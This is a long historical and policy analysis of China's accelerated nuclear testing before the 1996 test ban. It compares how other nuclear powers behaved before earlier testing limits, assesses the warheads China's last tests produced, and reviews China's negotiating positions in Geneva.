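American analysts followed the preparations at Lop Nur, China's test site, and several of their reports are now public. The National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington that obtains secret documents under freedom of information law, published 33 items on Russian and Chinese testing in a collection edited by Jeffrey Richelson. Richelson (2006) summarises each one in *U.S. Intelligence on Russian and Chinese Nuclear Testing Activities, 1990-2000*.

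On 19 February 1993, a daily briefing for about two hundred American officials reported that China planned to speed up its testing. The analysts linked the plan to growing international pressure for a complete ban in 1996. They wrote this eleven months before the Geneva negotiations opened and just before the pace of testing became a public controversy.

The best-known item is a joint memorandum by the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency, *Chinese Nuclear Testing: Racing Against a Comprehensive Test Ban*. In the introduction, the analysts discuss the links between faster testing, the modernisation of China's weapons and the approaching treaty. Censors removed most of the later parts, which cover test activity, modernisation and the outlook. Richelson dates the memorandum to 30 September 1994 and Schneider dates it to 5 October 1995, but they mean the same document, since Schneider refers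 readers to the Archive's copy. The analysts would have seen six of the eleven tests by the earlier date and nine by the later one.

The title alone doesn't prove that China was racing. So much of the text has been removed that nobody outside the US government can tell whether the analysts had intercepted Chinese discussions of the deadline or had inferred the motive from the timing. But the other items show that China intended to test faster than it managed to, so the number of tests understates how much it wanted to do before the ban. China tested only once in 1993, the year of the reported acceleration. A CIA article of October 1994 described delays in the programme. In March 1995 analysts wrote that China needed to test to stay on schedule, and in July they discussed whether it could complete an ambitious plan for the year and how delays might affect its willingness to join the treaty.

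The Chinese designers were unsure whether they would finish in time. In June 1993 Hu Side, who had helped write the 1986 report and was now deputy director of the weapons academy, met a group of American scientists and arms control advocates in Beijing. The Natural Resources Defense Council's record of the meeting, *The Comprehensive Test Ban* (1993), reports that the Chinese side was working on insensitive explosive and needed only a few more tests, but could not be certain of finishing by 1996. It also reports that they did not want to go on testing forever. One participant asked whether talks without a time limit, combined with a quota of perhaps 20 tests, would not be more reasonable than a three-year deadline. China conducted seven more tests after that meeting.

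The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported in November that outside experts all agreed China was rushing to finish its tests because it saw support for a ban growing.

### Protests and promises

China's test of 5 October 1993 broke an informal halt in nuclear testing. No country had tested for a year, and the Clinton administration had asked every nuclear power to refrain. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Seeks to Head Off China A-Test* (1993) reported in September that American officials had spent several weeks campaigning at a high level to persuade Beijing to call off the test. They had already admitted that they might fail.

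Bill Clinton responded by ordering the US Department of Energy to prepare for American tests the following year. According to a statement in the *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1993), his final decision would depend partly on how far China and others had responded to the appeal for a global moratorium, and on progress towards a treaty. The threat was plausible because Congress had allowed up to 15 tests before September 1996. The United States did not carry out any of them.

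The test of 15 May 1995 caused more anger because of its timing. Four days earlier, at the conference that extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the nuclear powers had promised "utmost restraint" in testing until a ban took effect. American analysts had said in March that China needed a test to keep to its schedule, so Beijing probably delayed it until the conference ended. Within ten days, according to Richelson's collection, the CIA was reporting that Japan might cut its grant aid to China below the previous year's amount. The Japanese public and the prime minister's coalition partners were demanding a response.

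After another Chinese test that year, Bellamy, a defence correspondent for The Independent in London, wrote that China was, like France, taking a last opportunity before the ban. Western weapons specialists still believed that China would accept the treaty. Their confidence rested on a series of promises, which had become firmer as the programme went on:

- In June 1993 the Chinese experts who met Hu Side's American guests said that China would consider stopping by a fixed date, possibly September 1996, if all the nuclear powers promised not to use nuclear weapons, or at least not to use them first.
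- In July 1993, when the United States announced that it would extend its own moratorium, American analysts described China's reply as noncommittal.
- In October 1993, on the day of its test, the Chinese government promised to work for a treaty by 1996.
- In October 1994, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported, Chinese officials were pledging to stop by 1996, or sooner if negotiators finished the treaty. They also said why they were still testing: China had the fewest warheads of the nuclear powers and needed to close the technological gap.
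- On 8 June 1996, after its second-to-last test date, the government announced that it would make one more test before September and then begin a moratorium.

China kept the last promise, testing on 29 July and starting its moratorium the next day. By then it had also dropped the condition its experts had mentioned in 1993, that the United States, Britain, France and Russia all promise never to use nuclear weapons first, since not all of them had done so. Promising to stop after one more test is easy for a government that has nearly finished testing, but the promise gave other countries something definite to check.

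### Missiles, money and readiness

Some of China's possible reasons for testing often in the 1990s would have applied without a ban. The new DF-31 and JL-2 missiles needed a light warhead, and Medalia cites reports that Chinese planners meant to use virtually the same one on five types of missile. This explains why China wanted the tests better than it explains why China wanted them by mid-1996. In 1997 the US Navy's intelligence office did not expect China to have a submarine able to carry the JL-2 before about 2005. Missile engineers need to know a warhead's size and weight years in advance, so the tests had to come well before the submarines, but the submarine schedule did not require China to stop testing in 1996.

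A shortage of money clearly slowed the programme in the 1980s. Zhao writes that under Deng Xiaoping the government did not even provide enough to make sure that the DF-5 could reach the American mainland, and Xue Bencheng recalled that funds for tests were hard to obtain. The shortage would have affected the test site first. According to Reed, Chinese engineers calculated the depth of a shaft in granite as 120 metres multiplied by the cube root of the yield in kilotons, so a 90-kiloton explosion needed a hole about 540 metres deep. In 1990 Chinese drillers advanced two metres a day, so a hole that deep took about nine months. By the same rule, the 420-kiloton test of May 1992 needed a 900-metre hole, which would have taken fifteen months at that rate. American crews, according to Medalia, typically finished a shaft in six to eight weeks.

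Such lead times help explain why the 1986 decision took so long to affect the pace of testing. They also mean that work on the shaft for the May 1992 test probably began by early 1991, more than a year before the United States stopped testing. More rigs would have allowed more tests at the same time, but they required money, and the leaders had increased funding partly because the designers warned them about a ban. Because the fear of a ban acted partly through funding, the two cannot be counted as separate causes.

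Technical readiness is the strongest rival explanation for when testing sped up. According to Schneider's summary of Zhang, China first demonstrated boosting with gas in the 1980s, in a test with a yield of only 420 tons. Ray quotes Yu Min as saying that the designers had worked out the principles of new miniaturised primaries by the end of that decade. Reed writes that when Stillman visited in 1990, China's weapon designers had only one computer that could simulate an implosion in two dimensions. It was in Changsha, about 1,300 kilometres from the designers in Beijing, who had to travel there to prepare the complex designs planned for 1992. They did not get a second machine, in Beijing, until 1993. China could hardly have tested these warheads much earlier, whatever it expected from the negotiations.

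Readiness explains the end of the series less well. After the burst of testing that ended in 1980, the designers waited almost two years before testing again, and after the one that ended in 1984 they waited two and a half. In the 1990s they kept testing despite delays, protests and the threat of lost aid. They set off two devices on 8 June 1996 and made the final test 51 days later. On the list of eleven dates, that is the shortest interval between any two underground tests in China's programme. The Geneva talks were due to finish that summer.

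The coming ban probably had little effect on when the new warheads were ready, but a considerable effect on how quickly China tested them afterwards. Without it, China would most likely have carried out many of the same tests over a longer period and then gone on to others.

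## How other nuclear powers behaved before a limit

Several times since 1958, a nuclear power has known that a limit on its testing was coming. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*, which lists every country's tests by year, shows that some powers tested far more than usual before a limit and others did not.

### Ten weeks in 1958

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it was halting its tests and asked the other powers to do the same. It had finished its largest series so far only days earlier, according to a US official history in the archive of ICAAD, a human rights organisation. The United States and Britain kept testing. On 22 August President Dwight Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests for a year once negotiations on a ban began. The talks were due to open on 31 October, so the weapon designers had ten more weeks to test.

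The US Atomic Energy Commission, which made and tested the country's warheads, reviewed with the Pentagon what it could still do before testing stopped. McCone (1958), in *Letter From the Chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission*, asked Eisenhower to approve nine explosions in Nevada "in light of the anticipated test suspension". Six of the nine were already planned. The commission also wanted up to seven safety tests, to check that a warhead would produce no significant nuclear reaction if its explosive went off by accident. Eisenhower agreed on 29 August, and the programme then grew. The official history lists 19 shots in Nevada that autumn, and lists that include the safety experiments give 37. The aim, according to another document in the ICAAD archive, was to complete as much of the American atmospheric programme as possible. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Concerning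 the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, said that the United States had stopped on 31 October with the series unfinished.

The Soviet Union had resumed testing by then. It tested intensively in the Arctic from late September to the end of October, and twice more on 1 and 3 November, after the talks had opened. Eisenhower said this released the United States from its offer, but he kept to the suspension.

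The United States carried out 77 tests in 1958, against an average of 23 a year over the previous three years, and the Soviet Union carried out 34, against an average of ten. Both programmes were already growing fast. The Soviet total had risen from nine in 1956 to 16 in 1957, so doubling again in 1958 was close to the earlier trend. The American total more than doubled from 32 in 1957, and McCone's letter explains part of the increase, so the case that there was a rush to test before the limit is much stronger for the United States. Britain, the weakest of the three, tested less in 1958 than in 1957.

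### The Soviet return in 1961

None of the three powers tested in 1959 or 1960. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961, which no treaty forbade, and carried out 59 tests by the end of the year and 79 in 1962. No weapons establishment can prepare 59 explosions in a few weeks, so Soviet designers must have been preparing during the moratorium. The United States resumed within weeks but managed only ten tests in 1961, with a combined yield of about 56 kilotons, followed by 96 tests in 1962.

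*United States Nuclear Tests, July 1945 to 31 December 1992* (Norris and Cochran, 1994) attributes the American peak of 1962, and another 29 tests in the first half of 1963, to anticipation of the partial ban. Its own data fit this poorly. The last American atmospheric test took place on 4 November 1962, nine months before the signing, and the tests of early 1963 were underground, where the treaty allowed them. The Soviet Union did not test at all in 1963. The American tests of 1962 were also a response to the Soviet series. The episode is weaker evidence of how states behave before a limit than of the danger of a halt that lets one side prepare in secret to end it.

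### A ceiling with 21 months' notice

On 3 July 1974 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty limiting US and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the limit took effect only on 31 March 1976. The Americans had planned the delay. Kissinger (1974), in *National Security Decision Memorandum 256*, passed on Nixon's decision that a ceiling should not start before January 1976. Nixon also ordered the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission to design a programme that would complete all essential tests above 100 kilotons by then. According to Nonpro Archive's *DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban* (2023), the two agencies had proposed a start no earlier than July 1976 and opposed any moratorium in the meantime.

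In the oral history *Ernest Graves*, Graves, an American general involved in the negotiations, recalls insisting on 18 months' notice of the limit and winning extra money for high-yield tests. He also takes credit for raising the ceiling from a proposed 50 kilotons to 150. Timerbaev, one of the Soviet negotiators, writes in his memoir *On the Threshold Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that the Soviet weapons and defence ministries wanted to keep a few explosions of 500 kilotons and one or two of more than a megaton. He adds that both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s. Both weapons establishments therefore asked for more time even though the limit would constrain them little.

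The number of American tests barely changed, at 22 in 1974, 22 in 1975 and 20 in 1976, but their total yield rose sharply. Norris and Cochran estimate that it was 804 kilotons in 1974, 4,048 in 1975 and 4,514 in 1976, with most of the 1976 total coming before the ceiling took effect. In 1977 it fell to 472. These estimates are rough, because the government usually announced only a range for each test and they assumed an average value within it. The United States had also exceeded 4,000 kilotons in 1968 and 1971. But together with Nixon's order, the jump in 1975 leaves little doubt that the Americans hurried to do the large tests while they could. The number of Soviet tests was also steady over the same three years, at 21, 19 and 21, but that alone doesn't show whether the Soviets hurried their large tests too.

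Both countries pledged to respect the ceiling from 1976, although the treaty did not enter into force until December 1990. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter began talks on a complete ban, but they failed. According to a chronology by the Joint Chiefs of Staff (1980), the American military chiefs advised continuing to test during the talks and delaying any ban until tests for key systems were complete.

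### The 15 tests the United States did not use

In autumn 1992 Congress ordered a nine-month halt to American testing. After that the government could make up to 15 tests, three of them with Britain, until 30 September 1996, when testing would end unless another country tested. Graham (2021), a former American arms control negotiator, says in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* that President George H. W. Bush signed the measure reluctantly, because it was part of a bill that also funded a particle accelerator in Texas. The White House hoped that a Chinese test would free the United States from the ban once it had used the 15. Congress had thus given the government four years' notice of the limit and a quota for a final series of tests.

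The Americans did not hurry before the halt. They tested six times in 1992, compared with seven times in 1991. In the spring of 1993 the weapons laboratories asked for all 15 tests. The physicist Frank von Hippel attended the meeting at which they made their case to Hazel O'Leary, the new energy secretary, and argued against them. von Hippel (2019), in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing*, describes why the request failed:

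- The law allowed a safety test only for adding a specific safety feature to an existing warhead. The laboratories had one to offer, insensitive explosive for submarine warheads, and the Navy had refused it.
- A reliability test required the president to certify that it was vital to national security, and the laboratories did not appear to have specific doubts about any warhead.
- The director of one laboratory told O'Leary, as von Hippel remembers it, that they could accept a halt if they received as much money for not testing as they had for testing.

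O'Leary advised against the tests. The defence secretary, the secretary of state and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs disagreed with her, but Clinton took her side. On 3 July 1993 he acknowledged that more tests could bring some improvements in safety and reliability, but said the harm to American efforts against the spread of nuclear weapons would outweigh them. Down To Earth's *US abandons plans to test weapons* (1993) reported that the administration had dropped a compromise plan for nine tests because of opposition in Congress. The White House then guaranteed the weapons programme at least $3.6 billion a year.

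Britain also lost its planned tests. Workers in Nevada had already drilled a hole about 490 metres deep for a British warhead and hung the instruments in a tower above it. The instruments were still there in 2019 and had become a tourist attraction.

China's test of October 1993 gave Clinton a reason to resume testing, but he did not. In a letter printed in the Congressional Record (1996), the White House denied any plan for a last round of tests between the treaty's completion and its entry into force. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*, the 1992 law lifts its ban on testing if a foreign state tests after September 1996. India's 1998 tests met that condition, but the United States has still not resumed testing.

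The American halt is the best evidence that a nuclear power need not rush to test before a limit. Halting was easier for the United States than for any other nuclear power, and the government paid its laboratories generously to accept it. But in 1958 and 1975, when the American lead was about as large, the government let the same laboratories rush.

### France's last six tests

President François Mitterrand suspended French testing in April 1992 and warned Bush by letter that he might reverse the decision if others did not follow his example. France had tested six times in 1991 and held no more tests before the announcement. In June 1995 the new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight tests between September and the following May. The Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995) reported that his military advisers had strongly recommended the tests to collect data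 for computer simulations, and that Chirac wanted to finish in time to sign the test ban.

France's atomic energy commission, CEA, still defends the series as vital for the move to simulation in *30 years for the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2026). But Chirac stopped after the sixth test, in January 1996, amid international protests and a boycott of French goods. Bellamy thought France had been late to see the ban coming and feared being left behind technically. France had tested about seven times a year before its moratorium, so the final series was smaller than a normal year's programme. At that rate it would have carried out about 26 tests between April 1992 and January 1996. France ratified the treaty in April 1998 and finished dismantling its Pacific test site that August.

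### The cases side by side

In the table, a country's usual rate is its yearly average over the last three years of testing before the period in question. China tested too seldom for a three-year average to mean much, so its usual rate is its yearly average for 1981 to 1989. All test counts come from the Arms Control Association.

| Country and limit | Notice | Tests before the limit | Usual tests per year | Pace compared with usual | What followed |
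|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1958 moratorium | 10 weeks | 77 in 1958 | 22.7 | 3.4 times | No tests until September 1961 |
| Soviet Union, 1958 moratorium | 10 weeks | 34 in 1958 | 10.3 | 3.3 times | No tests until September 1961 |
| Britain, 1958 moratorium | 10 weeks | 5 in 1958 | 4.3 | 1.2 times | No tests until 1962 |
| Soviet Union, 1963 partial ban | No fixed date | 138 in 1961–62 | 19.7 | 3.5 times | No tests in 1963, then underground only |
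| United States, 1963 partial ban | No fixed date | 106 in 1961–62 | 42.3 | 1.3 times | Underground tests only |
| United States, 150-kiloton ceiling | 21 months | 42 in 1975–76 | 24.3 | 0.9 times (yield 5.7 times) | Smaller tests |
| Soviet Union, 150-kiloton ceiling | 21 months | 40 in 1975–76 | 20.7 | 1.0 times | Smaller tests |
| United States, 1996 cut-off | 4 years | 0 of 15 allowed | 7.0 | 0 | No tests since |
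| France, 1996 test ban | Target from 1993, firm from May 1995 | 6 in five months | 7.0 | 0.9 of a usual year | Ratified in 1998 |
| China, 1996 test ban | Target from 1993, firm from May 1995 | 11 in 1990–96 | 0.8 | 2.0 times | Moratorium, not ratified |

China's doubling of its testing rate was modest next to the American and Soviet bursts of 1958, but it lasted much longer. Among the five nuclear powers in the 1990s, only China tested faster than its usual rate. France completed a few tests, and the other three had stopped. Other powers have also wanted to finish testing before a limit, but China's government acted on that wish when most of the others did not.

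Weapon designers or their military backers asked for more tests or more time before a limit in Washington in 1958, 1974, 1977 and 1993, in Moscow in 1974, in Beijing in 1986 and in Paris in 1995. Eisenhower, Nixon, Chirac and the Chinese leadership agreed, and Clinton refused. This supports Zhao's view that weapons establishments press for more and leaders decide how much to give them. It also means that a rush to test is hard to predict from a country's technical position alone.

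Being behind does not reliably predict whether a country will rush to test before a limit. France and China were behind the United States in the 1990s and wanted last tests, but the United States rushed in 1958 when it was ahead. Britain was behind both times and did not rush, though by 1993 it could not have tested without American permission.

In 1958, ten weeks' notice was enough for a rush of tests, when most of the devices were already in preparation. In 1974 the weapons establishment bargained for a delay before the limit took effect because it had tests to finish. Long notice did not cause a rush in 1992. Still, a government that asks for a late starting date may be showing how much work it wants to do first.

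Governments seem to speed up testing least before halts they declare themselves and can end at will. The Soviet Union carried out 27 tests in 1984 and only ten in the seven months before its moratorium of August 1985, and France did not speed up before its suspension in 1992. Two exceptions came in 1958. The Soviet Union announced a halt that March just after a record series of tests, and the United States carried out a burst of tests that autumn before a suspension that Eisenhower had offered for only a year.

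## What the last tests gained and what stopping cost

China's final test series seems to have produced two light missile warheads, one of which probably arms most of its nuclear force today. By stopping, China gave up the chance to prove newer warheads, and it had far fewer past tests to draw on than the United States, Russia or France.

### Two light warheads

*Development of China's Nuclear Warhead Miniaturization and Its Strategic Implications* (Zhang, 2025) argues that China can build smaller and lighter warheads than outsiders had assumed, and that more of its missiles could therefore carry several at once. The figures below come from Zhang's book on Chinese testing, as Schneider quotes them. The yields per kilogram are calculated by dividing each warhead's yield by its mass.

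| | "535" | "5×5" |
|---|---|---|
| Tested | 1992 | Between 1992 and 1996 |
| Weight | 210 kg | 95 kg |
| Yield | 425 kilotons | 95 kilotons |
| Yield per kilogram | 2.0 kilotons | 1.0 kiloton |
| Primary | Gas-boosted, round | Gas-boosted, oval |
| Intended missile | DF-31 | DF-41 |
| Closest American warhead | W88 ("535" is 80% as efficient) | W76 ("5×5" is 90% as efficient) |

Zhang made up the name "5×5" because the real designation is unknown. The W88 and W76 are warheads for American Trident submarine missiles. Schneider does not explain what Zhang means by "efficient". If it means yield per kilogram, the percentages imply about 2.5 kilotons per kilogram for the W88 and 1.1 for the W76. In both countries the smaller warhead does worse on this measure, so the lower efficiency of the "5×5" does not mean that Chinese warhead design had got worse.

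The "5×5" warhead is lighter than the "535", so a missile can carry more of them. Five "535" warheads weigh 1,050 kilograms, and for the same weight a missile could lift eleven "5×5" warheads, leaving aside the heat shields and the stage that releases them. Medalia adds that lighter warheads let a missile fly further, help it get past missile defences and make mobile and submarine missiles practical.

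Both yields fit Reed's list of Chinese tests. The "535" matches the explosion of 21 May 1992, and three later 90-kiloton explosions, in October 1994, August 1995 and June 1996, are close to Zhang's figure for the "5×5". Designers proving a new warhead would have fired it several times at about the same yield.

The weights are harder to check, because seismometers can't measure them. They depend on Zhang's reading of Chinese sources. Zhao describes those sources as open, but Schneider writes that Zhang claims unique access. American specialists who usually disagree with Schneider have accepted much of Zhang's work. The Federation of American Scientists, whose researchers publish the most widely used estimates of nuclear arsenals, calls Zhang's test data "highly valuable", and its analysts now use Zhang's yields in their tables.

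### Why older estimates were lower

Before Zhang's work, outsiders believed China had stopped testing with a much heavier warhead. In 2004 the arms control researcher Jeffrey Lewis estimated that the warheads China had developed by about 1990 weighed roughly 500 kilograms and yielded hundreds of kilotons. Kulacki, writing when the latest figures were for 2010, judged that the warhead from the final test series was too large for the DF-31 to carry more than one.

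Kulacki cited three American assessments from 2001 and 2002. General John Shalikashvili, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reported to the president that without tests above detectable levels China would have trouble putting several warheads on a mobile missile. The National Intelligence Council thought this would be difficult and costly. A committee of the National Academy of Sciences concluded that China would need more nuclear tests to do it.

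Kulacki's table gives the DF-31 a payload of about 1,000 kilograms. Two 500-kilogram warheads would use all of it, leaving nothing for the parts that aim and release them, while two "535" warheads would use less than half. If the old 500-kilogram figure is right, China stopped testing before it had a warhead light enough for a mobile missile to attack several targets, but if Zhang is right, it already had two such designs.

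Recent American statements fit Zhang's figures better. In 2023 General Anthony Cotton, the head of US Strategic Command, told the Senate that the DF-31A could reach the continental United States with multiple warheads. Schneider points out that this would require a warhead like the "535" or "5×5". But in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, Kristensen, Korda and colleagues still count one warhead on each DF-31A, and write only that the larger DF-41 and the submarine-launched JL-3 could use either warhead.

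The figure of ten 165-kilogram warheads on a DF-41, attributed to China's Rocket Force, does not settle the matter, because Schneider's source for it is a discussion thread on an internet forum. That weight also matches neither of Zhang's warheads, and Schneider can reconcile the two accounts only by supposing that China later modified its designs.

### Did China copy American warheads?

In May 1999 a committee of the US House of Representatives, led by the Republican congressman Christopher Cox, reported that China had stolen classified information on seven American warheads, including the W88 and the W76, and might also have acquired computer codes from American weapons laboratories. According to a summary by the Wisconsin Project, a research group that tracks weapons programmes, the W88 information came from the Los Alamos laboratory in the mid-1980s and covered the warhead's weight, size,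 explosive power and internal arrangement. The group added that China had not built a weapon system using this information, but that American analysts believed China had tested a similar warhead in the mid-1990s.

Chinese scientists insist that they made these advances themselves, according to *China and weapons of mass destruction*, a volunteer-written encyclopedia article on Fandom. Schneider reports that Zhang largely agrees, even though Zhang compares the "535" to the W88. Schneider finds the likeness suspicious and thinks the "535" could be a Chinese adaptation of the W88, at least in its secondary.

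The likeness is weak evidence, because designers in any country who want the most yield from the least weight will work towards similar warheads. The dates do not fit well either. The American analysts put the W88-like test in the mid-1990s, but Zhang dates the "535" to 1992 and says the later tests were for the "5×5", which is closer to the W76.

The number of tests doesn't suggest a shortcut either. Excluding the test that China probably made for Pakistan, China developed two warheads over ten test dates. That is five tests per warhead, close to the American average of six that Garwin gave. The comparison is rough because the "535" also drew on work from the 1980s and some of the ten tests may have had other purposes.

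But Zhang's doubts about espionage rest on Chinese accounts, and Zhao writes that since the late 1990s the Chinese state has promoted its weapon scientists as models of patriotism. A memoirist who had worked from a stolen design would probably not have been free to say so.

Even a complete theft would not have made the tests unnecessary. Chinese designers would have learned from the W88's size, weight and yield that such a warhead was possible and which ideas were worth pursuing, which could have saved them years. They would not have learned whether a version built in China, with Chinese explosives and plutonium parts, would work. The theft probably happened in some form and probably helped, but nobody outside the two governments can say by how much. The computer codes, if China got them, would have been more useful after 1996 than before.

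### What a short test record costs

Medalia gives these totals for the five long-standing nuclear powers:

| Country | Tests | Multiple of China's total |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 23 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 16 |
| France | 210 | 4.7 |
| Britain | 45 | 1 |
| China | 45 | 1 |

The American figure leaves out 24 joint tests with Britain in Nevada, which make up more than half of the British total. British designers could therefore draw on an ally's experience, but Chinese designers had no such ally.

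After a ban, designers have to rely on computer codes adjusted to match the results of real tests. These codes are fairly reliable for devices similar to those tested, but less so for unfamiliar ones. American designers could check theirs against about 150 recent tests of modern weapon types, whereas China carried out fewer than 20 tests of any kind after 1980. Stolen American codes would have reduced this disadvantage, because their adjustments reflect American test results.

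China also has few proven designs to fall back on. *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (Kristensen and colleagues, 2026) estimates the number and yield of the warheads on each type of missile. Its estimates add up to 570 warheads of 425 kilotons, out of about 620 in the whole stockpile. Kristensen and colleagues mostly infer which warhead each missile carries, but if they are roughly right, more than 90 per cent of China's warheads may share one design, the "535", which China first tested in 1992. If its engineers found a serious fault in that design, they could not confirm a repair with a full test, and they would have little to replace it with. The United States still has several types of warhead in service.

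China's record was better than one would expect from the number alone. Medalia thinks Chinese scientists tried to learn as much as possible from each explosion, especially in tunnels. Schneider adds that China does not apply the American rule that an accidental detonation must have no more than a one-in-a-million chance of yielding more than four pounds of TNT. Its designers can therefore put in extra plutonium or uranium to make sure a warhead works. According to Kulacki, Chinese weapons experts are very confident that their existing warheads will explode as tested.

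The cost of stopping therefore fell mainly on warheads that China had not yet designed. Kristensen and colleagues write that significantly different designs would probably require more test explosions. *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs (PISM), says China may still want a warhead of 1 to 10 kilotons for use against military bases in Asia and a much smaller warhead for hypersonic missiles, which fly fast and manoeuvre on the way to the target.

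China could probably make a low-yield warhead without a new test. Zhang, as Schneider reports, says designers can lower the yield of the "535" by reducing the highly enriched uranium in its secondary or leaving it out. Kristensen and colleagues point out that the United States did something similar when it made a low-yield version of the W76. A much smaller warhead for a hypersonic missile would be harder because it would need a new primary.

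A country that has run few tests also has more to gain from the next one. NPR's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026) reported that some experts argue against a return to American testing because China would learn far more from each additional explosion. The same reasoning implies that each test prevented by a ban is a greater loss to China than to the United States.

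### Who lost more from the freeze?

Schneider argues that the United States lost more, because it froze its warheads in 1992 while China went on improving its own. Eight of China's eleven test dates came after the last American test, including all those known to involve work on the "5×5".

Stopping later clearly helped China. But on Zhang's figures, the extra years only brought its warheads close to American ones already in service. A freeze in 1996 left the United States with slightly better warheads and far more test data. The 15 tests Washington chose not to conduct were also probably worth less to it than further tests would have been to China.

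Schneider's stronger point is that a test ban does not limit warhead numbers, and that China has since used its tested designs to build up quickly. Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*, writes that China's arsenal has grown from about 290 warheads in 2019 to an estimated 620 today, using designs completed before testing stopped. The US Defense Department expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030.

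China had its new warhead designs by 1996 but did little with them for two decades. Zhang (2026) estimates in *China's Uranium Enrichment Expansion* that the country's warhead stockpile stayed in the low 200s for more than thirty years. American forecasts of growth were wrong for a long time. The Defense Intelligence Agency projected in 1984 that China would have more than 800 warheads by 1994, and in 1999 that it would have more than 460 by 2020. The Pentagon's count in 2020 was in the low 200s.

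Zhang attributes the delay to which country China's leaders saw as their main adversary. In the 1980s they judged their force large enough to strike back at Soviet cities, and in 1987 China stopped producing plutonium and highly enriched uranium for weapons. After 2011 they came to see the United States as the main adversary, and they settled the scale of the new force during the military reforms of 2015 and 2016. On this account, China's leaders decided how many warheads to build twenty years after the 1990s tests that determined which warheads they could build.

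Fissile material is the other limit. Zhang estimates that China's old stock was enough for about 700 modern warheads if highly enriched uranium is the constraint, and about 830 if plutonium is. That assumes about 20 kilograms of uranium and 3.5 kilograms of plutonium per warhead. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Modernizing from Behind* (2018), the United States has 253 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 38.3 tonnes of plutonium in or available for weapons. Those amounts are 18 and 13 times China's.

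These figures make the most alarming forecasts look unlikely. Schneider cites the analyst Rick Fisher, who drew on Zhang's book to suggest that China could have between 6,328 and 8,260 warheads by 2035. Zhang thinks a new enrichment plant at Emeishan could supply enough uranium for that many if it made nothing else. But at 3.5 kilograms per warhead, even the lower number would need about 22 tonnes of plutonium, and China has 2.9 tonnes. Kristensen and colleagues cite an estimate that two new breeder reactors could together make a little over 330 kilograms a year. At that rate, making the remaining 19 tonnes would take nearly 60 years.

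Under the freeze, the United States gave up improvements that its government did not think were worth pursuing, while China gave up later generations of warheads but kept the ones it needed for a buildup that the ban allowed. China's loss looked larger in 1996 because its designers had more left to learn. It has mattered less since then because China could expand its arsenal with the designs it had.

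### Finished, or stopped with work undone?

By July 1996 China had very probably finished a miniaturised warhead before a ban, as its designers had set out to do in their 1986 report. The evidence includes the three explosions of about 90 kilotons, Xue's "great spanning leap", and China's later buildup, which was based on these warheads. Even if Reed's Chinese sources were right that the later tests were only for safety, China had a usable new warhead when it stopped testing.

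The evidence is strongest for the "535", whose yield appears in more than one source and which specialists of different political views now accept. It is weaker for the "5×5", because the warhead's weight and its link to particular tests depend on Zhang, and Kristensen and colleagues do not assign it to any missile with confidence. If the "5×5" were much heavier than 95 kilograms, China would still have had a good single warhead for its mobile missiles, but the effort to put many warheads on one missile would have been incomplete.

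China also left work unfinished. Schneider reports from Zhang's book that Chinese designers were developing another warhead, which combined the new oval primary with a larger yield and would have weighed less than the "535". None of the tests after May 1992 yielded more than about 150 kilotons, so China cannot have tested a 400-kiloton-class warhead with that primary at full yield. It might have tested one at reduced yield, as the Americans had to do with their largest warheads after 1976. Without the ban, this warhead would have been an obvious reason to continue testing.

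China had finished its main task, but that may not be why it stopped. On 8 June 1996, the day of the last 90-kiloton explosion, Beijing promised to stop after one more test, so the designers must have had little time to study the result before their government committed itself. They may already have been confident, or the leaders may have decided that the deadline mattered more than any remaining doubts. Nothing yet published shows what China would have done if the 8 June test had failed.

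## Why China signed and has not ratified

While China's designers were finishing their tests, its diplomats in Geneva were negotiating the treaty that would end them. The diplomats eventually dropped the demands that could have allowed more Chinese nuclear explosions, and held out longest over inspections and which countries had to join. China signed in September 1996, but its legislature has had the treaty for more than twenty years without approving it.

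### What China asked for in Geneva

The Conference on Disarmament had 38 members when the talks opened in January 1994, any of which could block a decision. The five nuclear powers also met privately to discuss which activities the treaty should not ban. Rebecca Johnson, who followed the talks for the Acronym Institute, describes both sets of meetings in *Unfinished Business*, a history published by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. China belonged to none of the conference's three blocs and was often alone in its position among the five.

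At the start of the negotiations, China's delegates asked for strict and precise definitions, because they feared that more advanced powers would use any loophole to keep improving their weapons. Yet China also wanted the treaty to forbid only weapon tests, with a very wide exemption for peaceful nuclear explosions. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried such explosions for mining and large construction projects, and had found that the cost, contamination and danger outweighed the benefits. According to the Acronym Institute's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), China wanted the new treaty organisation's executive council to decide on requests for peaceful explosions.

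Sha Zukang argued that no arms control treaty should hinder the peaceful use of science. He also cited Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised non-nuclear states a share in the benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions. Opponents replied that weapon designers can learn from any nuclear explosion, whatever its official purpose, and that inspectors could hardly rule out a military benefit.

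China had some support at first for allowing peaceful nuclear explosions. Algeria and Iran showed interest, and scientists from Russia's atomic ministry supplied Beijing with technical arguments, although Moscow officially said it would not block a ban. At the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference in spring 1995, Australia and about 40 other countries submitted a paper noting that no country had an active programme of peaceful explosions and that nobody had asked the International Atomic Energy Agency for one. China had some sentences removed but could not dispute the facts.

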